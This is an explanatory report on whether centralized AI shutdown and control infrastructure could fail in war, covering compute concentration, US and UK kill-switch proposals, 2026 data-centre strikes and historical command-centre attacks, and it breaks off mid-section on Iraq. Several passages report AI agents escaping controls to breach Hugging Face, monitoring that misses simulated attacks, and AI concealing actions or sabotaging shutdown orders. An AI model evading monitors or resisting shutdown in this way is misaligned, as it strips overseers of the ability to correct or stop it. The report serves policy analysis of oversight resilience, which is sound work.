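# Is centralized AI control and shutdown infrastructure a wartime single point of failure?

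## What is centralized AI control, and how concentrated is it?

Centralized AI control is any arrangement in which a few sites, a few people or one authority can keep advanced AI running or shut it down. The most capable AI systems run on specialised chips, often tens of thousands at a time, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. A small number of companies own most of these sites and decide which models run on them. Legislators in Washington and London have proposed letting a minister order a dangerous system shut down, and some researchers want an international body to monitor most of the world's AI chips.

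Most people who propose a central off switch are thinking of accidents, such as an AI system ignoring its instructions or attacking other computers. In a war, an adversary would also want to break the switch or use it. The strikes on data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine in 2026 make this a real threat.

A single point of failure is a part whose loss alone stops the whole system from doing its job. Whether something qualifies therefore depends on which system and which job one means. If a company is training its next model at a campus in Texas, losing that campus might stop the training but reduce the world's AI capacity only slightly.

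### Three layers that can fail separately

Compute means the chips, power and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems. The control centre is the people, facilities and keys that a company or government uses to supervise those systems, permit them to run or order them to stop. The shutdown mechanism is what carries out an order to stop, and it consists of the software that cuts off users, the controls that halt servers and the building's circuit breakers.

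An attack can disrupt one of these jobs without disrupting the others. Destroying a data centre removes compute and also acts as a crude shutdown, but a missile that hits the office where engineers hold the authority to stop a model may leave every chip running. What the model does next depends on whether its designers chose shutdown on command, in which systems run until they receive an order to stop, or a dead-man's switch, in which they stop unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run.

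Destruction is the most visible way to lose a layer, but an enemy can also take it over. Someone who steals the keys that authenticate a stop order can use the shutdown mechanism themselves. Whoever holds a layer can also use it for coercion, for instance by threatening to cut an ally off from models that its hospitals and army rely on. Protecting against one of these dangers can make another worse. For example, storing copies of a key in ten cities makes it harder to destroy them all, but gives a thief more places to steal one.

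Concentration in one layer does not imply concentration in another. On 20 October 2025, a fault in the software that manages network addresses for one of Amazon's databases in northern Virginia erased the address that other programs used to find the database. Services around the world failed for hours. Nobody had damaged a server, but programs relied on a single directory to find the many machines. One official can also hold legal power over machines in dozens of places.

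### Where the compute is

AI compute is very concentrated by country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman et al., 2025), a study connected with Epoch AI, assembled data on 500 AI supercomputers and found about 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China. Companies' share of the total rose from roughly 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, mostly as the share held by governments and universities fell. The country split is approximate because the dataset covers perhaps 10–20% of the world's capacity and owners in China have reasons not to disclose their systems.

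In June 2025, *The New York Times* used data from Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu at the University of Oxford to report that only 32 countries hosted large data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of the facilities that other organisations rent for AI work. A country can therefore host a data centre that is controlled from another continent.

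AI computing capacity is much less concentrated by site. In November 2025 Epoch AI used satellite images and permits to study thirteen of the largest American AI campuses. It estimated that together they held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, or a little over 1% each on average. Epoch expected several of them to reach a gigawatt of power each during 2026, so the largest are probably now above that average. Even so, destroying one campus would not stop AI in the United States or worldwide.

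A single company that loses its largest supercomputer in the middle of a training run may have nowhere comparable to resume it. The leading system that Pilz and colleagues recorded in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, held 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts. Service to customers is easier to restore, because a finished model is a file, and copies of it can run wherever there are enough suitable chips.

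Counting data centres also overstates how independent they are, because one fault can affect many of them at once. In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to drop off the grid together and switch to backup power. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the grid's reliability, put the loss of demand at about 1,500 megawatts.

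Control centres are much harder to count. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, but companies do not publish how many people can stop a leading model, which offices those people work from or where the keys are kept, and it would be unwise to do so. The number of people is probably small. If so, control may well be more concentrated than the compute it governs, and the figures above would not show this.

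### What armed forces run on commercial clouds

Armed forces rely on the same companies, though sometimes on separate machines. In December 2022 the US Department of Defense gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle places on the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract worth up to $9 billion that covers cloud work at every level from unclassified to top secret. Office systems, logistics and software development can run in the commercial clouds or in sections reserved for government. Secret and top-secret work, including much intelligence analysis, runs in separate facilities that the cloud companies build without a connection to the public internet. Nuclear command uses dedicated military networks, and missiles and many drones carry their own processors.

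Isolating military systems from the internet prevents attacks through it, but doesn't protect the equipment from missiles or end the army's dependence on the company that supplies and maintains it. Still, because of this separation, losing a commercial campus would probably hurt a modern force's supply, planning and analysis well before it affected the force's ability to fire weapons.

### How a company stops a model now

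A company can stop one of its own models by closing an account or canceling the credentials that customers' programs use to reach the model, by halting the server software that answers requests, or by powering down the machines. It has no single off switch because powerful systems run across many computers at once, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

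Companies are now building procedures around these basic tools. OpenAI rebuilt its own after an incident in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped their intended controls and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios, an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. This default is cautious, but it still relies on a person who is awake, reachable and able to send the command. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases, which would remove the person and make shutdown depend entirely on the monitor.

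A stop order is of little use if nobody knows it is needed, and monitoring can miss attacks. In its work on the risks of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Half of the attacks got past the monitoring every time, and only eight triggered the alarm in all ten trials.

Other designs take away what an agent needs in order to act. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account, and then block the agent's credentials. This deals with jobs the agent may already have started on other companies' machines, which continue after the model's power is cut.

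A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, written for the financial industry, explains why closing a data center is a clumsy way to shut down AI. If a model runs in only one facility, closing that facility can end a training run or take a service offline. But firms that need uninterrupted service pay for automatic failover, which starts copies of the software in another region and moves traffic there, so the service may slow down rather than stop. Meanwhile, the closure cuts off everyone else in the building, which in finance could include trading and settlement systems unrelated to the emergency. Failover would also keep a service running after a bombing, at least where a company has paid for enough spare capacity elsewhere.

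### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main American proposal to let the government shut down AI systems is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The details below come from the 13 July draft that Lieu posted.

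The bill would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. Companies under those rules would have to keep the technical ability to:

- stop inference, meaning the running of a trained model to produce answers;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
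- shut the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, reducing its compute, disabling one capability, or moving an operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The drafters evidently recognized that a shutdown can itself cause harm, since the Secretary would also have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

The rules would cover only very large businesses. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must offer the system to outsiders, and it and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt, and the Secretary would revise the definitions every year. The rules therefore would not cover a model that a company keeps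 to itself, nor would they cover incidents during structured testing. These exclusions are odd because the Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out. On a plain reading, an army that runs a model on its own isolated machines would also be exempt, since it earns no revenue from the model, though its supplier might not be.

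The Secretary alone could order a shutdown, again through CISA's director, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the country's intelligence chief. The power begins only once the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. That term includes:

- unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- an AI system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
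- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend;
- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one.

So the Secretary could not order a stop merely because enemy troops were approaching a data centre.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Fines would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

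The draft does not require the mechanism to survive an attack. It does not require backup communications, a second site for sending or receiving orders, rehearsals, or a way to tell genuine orders from forged ones. It names no alternate if the Secretary and CISA's director are both out of reach. A Secretary could add these measures by rule or recommend them in the voluntary standards that the bill would require within 180 days. The sabotage clause touches on the problem, perhaps by accident, because it does not say that the saboteur must be an AI. An enemy who blocked a shutdown order would therefore create legal grounds for a second one, but that order would presumably have to travel by the same route.

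The bill would concentrate legal authority in one department but leave the shutdown machinery with each company. No single strike could disable every company's off switch, but decisions would depend on one office.

The bill is not law. In late November 2026 it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants the bill passed in the lame-duck session, the last weeks before a new Congress sits in January.

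### British proposals for emergency powers

Britain has debated AI shutdown powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the country's rules on securing the networks behind essential services. Labour backbencher Alex Sobel proposed the fullest version in an amendment supported by Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a whole data centre, or of AI systems that it hosts. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational compromise, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk.

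This covers more wartime cases than the American draft does. Serious damage to national defence or intelligence counts as a catastrophic risk, and the AI system need not have acted on its own, so an enemy's deliberate use of it could qualify. Sobel also addressed some of what Lieu's draft omits. Operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, provide secure channels for the minister, and hold regular exercises to check that a direction can arrive safely and take effect. The exercises would reveal faults before a real order had to be sent, though a determined enemy could still defeat the arrangement.

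The House of Commons had not considered the shutdown amendment by 3 June 2026. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports that the Commons debated the bill on 16 June and voted on three amendments. One of them, on a strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology, lost by 255 votes to 77. In September, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones was seeking both an AI kill switch and a power to close data centres in a national security emergency. The return of the shutdown proposal in the House of Lords suggests that the Commons had not adopted it.

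The government has gone its own way:

- In August it proposed that a senior minister could order companies in critical sectors, data centres included, to stop using a supplier's products or to disable equipment already installed. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, noted that it could do so without naming the supplier.
- By early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, as Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported.
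- On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced a specialist capability for responding to major incidents that involve AI agents.
- Days later the government tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. That is the description given by a critic, Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, who expected 26 October to be the only real chance for Parliament to examine it.

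Of these, the August proposal comes closest to a switch, and it is aimed at a supplier's equipment more than at a running model.

Much of the AI that Britain might want to stop is outside the country. Smith argues that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. A British order could shut down a data center in Slough, but the model's other copies and the people who supervise them could be in Virginia and California.

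### Gathering the chips under a treaty

Some researchers want far more centralization than either legislature has considered. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose leaders believe that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction, published a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and a colleague. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for its 2023 model GPT-4. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility, where monitors could check how it was being used.

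The case for centralizing chips is that neither Washington nor Beijing would halt its own AI development on the other's word, so each needs a way to verify that the other has stopped. Software is hard to track because anyone can copy it without leaving a trace. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects made in a few factories, and large numbers of them use a conspicuous amount of power. Inspectors can count chips kept in known places, but chips scattered across thousands of ordinary offices could keep training a forbidden model undetected. Centralizing the chips also means the parties don't have to destroy them, so existing AI services could continue under observation. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that better training methods could make dangerous work possible with less computing power than the limits cover.

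Anyone who shares their estimate of the danger will find the trade-off reasonable, because a wartime vulnerability is serious but less bad than extinction. Under the treaty, the chips could also be spread across many sites, as long as the other side knows where they are.

A different proposal would leave the chips where they are and centralize the permission to use them. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested building AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence, a cryptographically signed permission to run for a limited time or amount of work. According to Axios, the think tank attached two conditions: engineers would have to harden the existing technology against tampering, and the countries with access to such chips would have to agree to put the mechanism in all of the most advanced ones. Licensing would make the place where licences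 are signed, which could be a single room, much more important to anyone who wants to stop AI than the location of any particular data centre.

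## What happened when data centres were struck in 2026?

In 2026, Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centres that housed compute and customers' stored data. No publicly known attack has yet hit a place where people license, supervise or shut down AI. The strikes are good evidence of how easily data centres fail and how long they take to replace, but weaker evidence about control centres, whose loss might cause no outage that the public would notice.

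### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Iran answered a joint American and Israeli military campaign by attacking Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March 2026, its drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS, quoted by Markovic (2026) in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region, and that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any war.

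AWS divides its service into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network connections, far enough from the next zone that a fire or flood should not reach both. A customer who runs in two zones should survive the loss of one. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and the entire region went offline.

On 21 July Iran attacked the Bahrain site again, this time with missiles. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* that by August Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region, including an Iranian facility hit by American forces. Goldman dates the first Bahrain attack to 30 April, which conflicts with Amazon's notices from March, but that may be the date the second zone was lost. The July missiles probably interrupted little,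 because Amazon's Bahrain region had gone offline in the spring, but they probably made repairs harder.

On 15 September AWS told customers that some of their data was permanently lost. It had given up on one of its three zones in the Emirates and on the whole Bahrain region, which several news reports understated as the loss of data at two facilities. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) explains that the damage in Bahrain spread across several zones and exceeded what even services designed to span zones could withstand. Only data kept exclusively in those places was lost, and most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them. Work on the other two Emirati zones was still unfinished six months after the drone strikes. AWS promised that its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027.

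It is not publicly known whether the strikes disrupted American military operations. The armed forces use Anthropic's model Claude on AWS for some intelligence tasks, and Kahn cites reports that they used it to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the campaign against Iran. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the Bahrain strike was meant to find out how far such centres supported the enemy's military, a claim on which AWS declined to comment. A large effect seems unlikely, since the most secret work runs in separate facilities and the rest could move to another region. But the people who would know have said nothing, and their silence is little evidence either way.

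### Kyiv's data centres

Russia's attacks on data centres began in early July with an indirect hit, which may have been accidental, that damaged one belonging to the cloud company De Novo in Kyiv. By the end of September, Russian strikes had damaged or destroyed about ten data centres in the city, some twice, according to the timeline in InternetUA's *Хмарні мішені* ("Cloud targets", 2026).

The effects varied between companies. On 23 September, strikes disrupted the internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. One provider, Utels, lost power at a data centre that held its core network equipment but reconnected most customers within about two hours. Another, Pautina, temporarily lost nearly half of its network, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*.

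Two days later a strike damaged a data centre of the telecoms company Datagroup, which kept every service running from backup sites. The next day another strike forced a Cosmonova data centre to shut down, and several television channels went off the air. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes both cases. Preparation seems to explain the different outcomes more than the size of the explosions does.

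Russia also struck some damaged sites again. The first strike on Cosmonova damaged only the premises, but the second put the data centre out of action. Parkovyi, another Kyiv site, suspended work after one attack and closed completely after a second on 29 September. Omega Telecom announced on 6 October that its data centre had also stopped operating, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Kyiv Omega Telecom data center shut by Russian strikes* (2026).

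The Ukrainian operators hit were mostly web hosts, telecoms companies and internet providers, and no major AI system is known to have depended on them. Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026) notes that Ukraine had also moved its critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022. The strikes therefore did less national damage than one might expect from the number of buildings hit.

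### Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte

Ukraine retaliated two days after Omega Telecom's announcement. Its main target was Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which runs a search engine, taxis, payments, email, a voice assistant called Alice and a cloud service that thousands of other businesses use. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), gives the dates of all five October strikes. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) includes Yandex's statements on its own sites.

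| Date | Place | Owner | Condition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Completely halted |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | Partly disabled |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex | Completely offline |
| 14 October | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank | Little disclosed |
| 18 October | St Petersburg | VKontakte, Russia's counterpart to Facebook | Little disclosed |

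The Balakovo strike may have reduced Sberbank's future capacity more than it disrupted current services. The Associated Press calls the site the bank's data centre and AI hub, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* says it was still under construction.

The Yandex strikes disrupted daily life immediately. Russians could not call taxis, pay for things or read their email. Banks, shops and news sites that rented Yandex's servers also went down, as did Pulkovo airport's website and services that people with diabetes use to monitor their glucose. Customers in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) quotes a user of Yandex's payment service who kept all their money there and could not buy food. Arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings.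 Yandex's voice assistant, Alice, and several AI chatbots also failed.

The share of Russia's computing that was hit depends on what is counted. The three sites were half of Yandex's six main data centres and together housed all three of its supercomputers. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) puts the facilities hit in October at roughly 11% of Russia's data centre capacity. That figure comes from Benson's article of 12 October, so it can't include the Sberbank and VKontakte sites, which Ukraine had not yet struck. Any national share is also larger if the total excludes cryptocurrency mines, which use a lot of power but mostly run machines that cannot host a bank's website or train a model.

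None of these percentages measures how much people relied on the sites. The Digital Economic Security Lab found that only about 5% of Russian public-sector web domains appeared to depend directly on Yandex, yet losing a modest part of the country's capacity disrupted services nationwide because so many private companies had put their systems in the same few buildings.

### What happened to the supercomputers

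Yandex trains its AI models on three supercomputers. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo, and Galushkin was at Vladimir. Early reports were probably wrong about the machines' condition.

Four computing specialists told T-invariant, a Russian-language science publication, that they were convinced Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Their reasoning, reported in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), is based on how Yandex cools its servers. Fans draw in outside air, push it through filters and blow it past the racks. In a fire, that air carries soot, which conducts electricity. The metal tracks on a modern circuit board are so close together that fine particles can bridge them and cause short circuits, and other products of the fire corrode the connections. A fire in one part of the building could therefore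 ruin a supercomputer in another. The specialists expected cleaning to take months and replacing damaged Nvidia chips to take years.

On 26 October Yandex said that the drones had not damaged any of its three supercomputers and that it had moved them all out. They were going to new computing sites, where they would again train language models, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). The company gave no date for finishing the work, according to Mamrov's report for the Russian state broadcaster, *"Яндекс" перевез свои суперкомпьютеры на новые площадки* (2026).

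Yandex has an obvious reason to play down its losses, but it had seen the machines, while the specialists were inferring their condition from the design of the cooling system. Moving all three within three weeks also makes more sense if most of the hardware had survived. So the company's account is probably closer to the truth. But even if the machines were undamaged, all three were out of service for at least two weeks, and possibly much longer.

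Forecasts made before that announcement deserve less weight. Four days before Yandex reported the machines safe, the Associated Press quoted Mikhail Klimarev, head of the Russian activist group Internet Protection Society, as saying that the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race". The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set Russia back but have minimal effect on the global race, because Russia was already years behind the United States and China.

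### Why a drill for one accident failed

Ukraine hit three of Yandex's six data centres in four days. Yandex had prepared for losing one by regularly shutting one down and shifting its load to the other five, as Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* explains, citing BBC News Russian.

Suppose a company splits its work equally among six equal data centres. If one fails, each of the other five must do a fifth more work, so none can normally run above five-sixths of its capacity, or 83%. If three fail, each of the remaining three must do twice as much, so none can normally run above 50%. Preparing for three losses instead of one therefore means leaving half the equipment idle instead of a sixth. In general, a company with n equal sites that wants to survive the loss of k of them can normally use at most (n − k)/n of its capacity.

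Yandex's actual sites differed in size, and Kaluga, the largest, kept partly running while Sasovo and Vladimir stopped altogether. The result still roughly matched the arithmetic. After the third strike, Yandex Cloud switched to emergency mode, which the analyst Eldar Murtazin took to mean that the company had run out of spare capacity. Yandex advised its customers to rent servers from its competitors.

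Few managers planning for accidents would have paid to leave half the equipment idle. If fires, floods and power cuts were to put each of the six sites out of action independently for one week in every hundred, three or more sites would be down in the same week only about once in 50,000 weeks, or roughly once in a thousand years.

The calculation works only if the failures are independent, and an enemy makes them depend on each other. Ukraine could use the same kinds of drone and the same planning against every site, and success at Sasovo was a reason to try Kaluga the next night. Unlike an accident, an attack can also be aimed at the largest building or the one with the supercomputers.

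Plans for accidents assume that engineers will repair one site before the next fails. The strikes on Yandex also came too close together for that. They were one or two days apart, and estimates for replacing the equipment ran to about six months, so the losses accumulated. Bahrain lost one zone weeks after another, which was still too soon for repairs to be finished. Repeat attacks on Cosmonova and Parkovyi also caused losses to accumulate, on a smaller scale.

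On the day of the third strike, Yandex changed its user agreement to exclude liability for drone and missile attacks. Meduza takes this as a sign that the company had not designed its data centres for such attacks. By November, Yandex had opened new zones at undisclosed locations and made backups the default for customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. The undisclosed locations suggest that Yandex had started planning for deliberate attacks, since secrecy doesn't protect a site from hazards such as floods.

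### Why the buildings are hard to defend

Data centres are large and immobile, and most stand above ground where satellites can see them. A typical one covers about 100,000 square feet, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and the original plan for the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi covered ten square miles. Their systems also depend on each other, so an attacker can shut down a site without hitting the servers. Cooling units and diesel generators often stand exposed outside the main halls, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, points out that knocking out some of the chillers can take a whole site offline. A drone carrying a fairly light explosive load can do lasting damage.

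Data centre owners have spent most of their security budgets on keeping out spies, saboteurs and car bombs with fences, guards, cameras and reinforced doors. These measures don't stop attacks from the air.

*Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) cites Jesse Marks, who argues that AI facilities are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than the oil refineries and desalination plants that Gulf states have defended for decades. Marks thinks their safety depends on whether governments make it a priority to protect them with the same air defences. The Associated Press, however, calls data centres even softer targets than refineries. The Russian case also casts doubt on Marks's remedy, because air defences near the Yandex sites failed, for reasons nobody has explained. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group says Russia has too few air defences to cover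 its territory. A small, rich country with only a few campuses to defend might do better.

Building underground is possible but slow and expensive. Larry Hall, who sells converted bunkers in Kansas, told Jones that a nuclear-hardened data centre costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice the price of one above ground. For a building of average size, that comes to about $200 million, excluding power, cooling and servers. Hall also estimated that construction would take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary site. He has a commercial interest in making bunkers look affordable, so the true premium is unlikely to be smaller than he suggests.

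Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest protection is to keep copies of the data in another region. This protects data and finished models, but not the chips. Yandex showed that computers can be moved to a new site, but its machines were already running before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and they are far smaller than the campuses American companies are building now. Moving the computers from one of those campuses would require a new site with a city's worth of electricity already available.

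### How long recovery took

Services came back before the damaged buildings were repaired. Utels was back in about two hours, and Datagroup's customers lost no service. Yandex took much longer, but by 11 November, a month after the last strike on its sites, it had restored most of the services interrupted by the October attacks. In the Gulf, most AWS customers restarted in other regions without waiting for repairs.

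Yandex said on 10 November that it had restored access to 97.16% of customer data in Yandex Cloud. It said it could not restore the other 2.84% because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports these figures and adds that the loss could amount to roughly 100,000 terabytes.

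It is unclear what total that percentage refers to. Yandex's wording suggests a share of all customer data in its cloud, but The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) describes it as a share of the data affected by the strikes. The estimate of 100,000 terabytes lost fits the first reading, since it implies a total of about 3.5 million terabytes. Under the second reading, if the strikes affected half of what Yandex stored, the loss would be about 50,000 terabytes. Neither figure measures how much the lost files mattered to their owners.

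Replacing damaged equipment takes the longest. Experts cited by the newspaper Kommersant estimated that it would take about six months to replace what the drones had damaged at Yandex, and most of the experts in the Associated Press report expected repairs to take months, if not years. Yandex withdrew its annual revenue forecast. Even Amazon, one of the world's largest buyers of computing hardware, had not fully repaired its Gulf sites after half a year, though continued attacks must account for part of that delay.

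AI chips are the hardest thing to replace, at least for Russia. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia's A100, an American design that Western export controls keep Russian companies from buying openly. If the soot had reached them, Yandex might have restored its taxi and email services within weeks but still been short of chips for training new models years later. An American company could order replacements legally, but it would have to wait its turn and find a building with enough power to run them.

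## Does destroying command centres disable an enemy?

There is no known attack on an AI control centre, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on military command centres. Armed forces call the people, facilities and communications through which they direct their troops command and control, or C2. An attack meant to disable an enemy by killing its leaders or destroying its headquarters is called decapitation.

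Arguments about decapitation often confuse breaking a technical network, killing a leader, and ending an enemy's ability to fight. A network that links radars to missile batteries can stop working while the country's dictator is unharmed. A country can lose its head of state and keep firing missiles for months. An army can also collapse while its headquarters is still sending orders. Attackers have broken networks fairly quickly and killed leaders less often, but they have seldom ended an enemy's ability to fight by either means alone.

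### Warden's theory and Pape's objection

John Warden, a US Air Force colonel, set out the modern case for decapitation in *The Enemy as a System* (1995). He pictured any enemy as five concentric rings, with leadership in the middle, followed by essentials such as electricity and oil, then roads and other infrastructure, then the population, and finally the armed forces on the outside. Armies have traditionally had to fight through the outer ring first. Aircraft can go straight to the middle and can strike many targets at once, which Warden called parallel attack. An enemy can repair gradual damage but may not cope with the same damage in one night. If the leaders can't be found, cutting their communications might work nearly as well. Fadok, comparing Warden with another American theorist, summed up the aim as total or partial physical paralysis.

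According to Davis, in *The USAF in the Persian Gulf War*, the idea shaped American air planning for Bosnia, Serbia and Afghanistan.

Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, disputes that destroying command centres disables an enemy. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), Pape analysed more than thirty air campaigns and concluded that bombing makes governments give in when it defeats their military strategy, but rarely when it targets their leaders, economy or people. In *The True Worth of Air Power* (2004), Pape argued that precise weapons had not changed this, because hitting a leader still depends on knowing where the leader is. Leadership targets are also so few that air forces could destroy them before precise weapons existed. Even when a strike succeeds, nobody can reliably predict whether the next government will be more willing to surrender.

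*Bombing to Win: Pape's Denial in the Nuclear Age and the Russia-Ukraine Context*, a critique from the US Air Force's university, objects that Pape judged air operations in isolation from the rest of the war. A more basic difficulty in applying Pape's book to AI is that he asked whether bombing changes a government's mind. Even if he is right, Warden's more modest claim that bombing can stop a system working for a while could still be true. An enemy that wanted to disable an AI control centre for one night would need only that temporary effect.

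### Britain's fighter control in 1940

The Royal Air Force (RAF) fought the Battle of Britain with a highly centralized warning system. Operators at about fifty coastal radar stations telephoned their readings to one filter room at Bentley Priory, north-west of London. Staff there compared overlapping reports, worked out how many German formations were really coming, and passed the result to regional groups, which chose the squadrons to send. Controllers at sector stations then guided the pilots by radio. They all had to work fast because a German formation could cross the Strait of Dover in about six minutes, less time than a squadron needed to take off and climb to meet it.

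The filter room seems to have been close to a single point of failure. Losing it would have badly weakened the defence, but observers on the ground would still have tracked aircraft once they crossed the coast, and they reported by a separate route. The RAF had moved the room underground in March 1940, and the Germans never made a serious attempt to destroy it.

On 12 August, German bombers attacked four radar stations on the south coast. Three were working again within hours. The fourth, at Ventnor on the Isle of Wight, was out of action for about eleven days, until a mobile set nearby took its place. Hermann Göring, the German air force's commander, doubted that the raids were achieving anything and largely ended them on 15 August.

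The sector stations were easier to damage. Their operations rooms stood above ground on airfields that the Germans were already bombing, and a single bomb could cut their telephone lines. At the end of August, raids wrecked the room at Biggin Hill, south of London, and the controllers moved into a village shop, where they could control only one squadron instead of the usual three. Keith Park, who commanded the fighters in south-east England, reported that bombing had badly damaged six of the seven sector stations there, and that the disruption was serious for about a week. On 7 September the Germans switched their main effort to London, which gave the stations time to recover.

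German intelligence had not worked out which airfields housed sector controllers or how radar reports reached the pilots, so the Germans didn't realise how important some of their targets were. Britain's air defence system survived partly because it had spare rooms and quick repair crews, and partly because the Germans misunderstood it.

### Iraq's air-defence network in 1991

The attack on KARI, Iraq's French-built air-defence network, is probably the best example of an attack on command and control that worked. A national operations centre in Baghdad supervised several regional centres, and each of those ran smaller centres that gathered radar reports and assigned targets to fighters and missile batteries.

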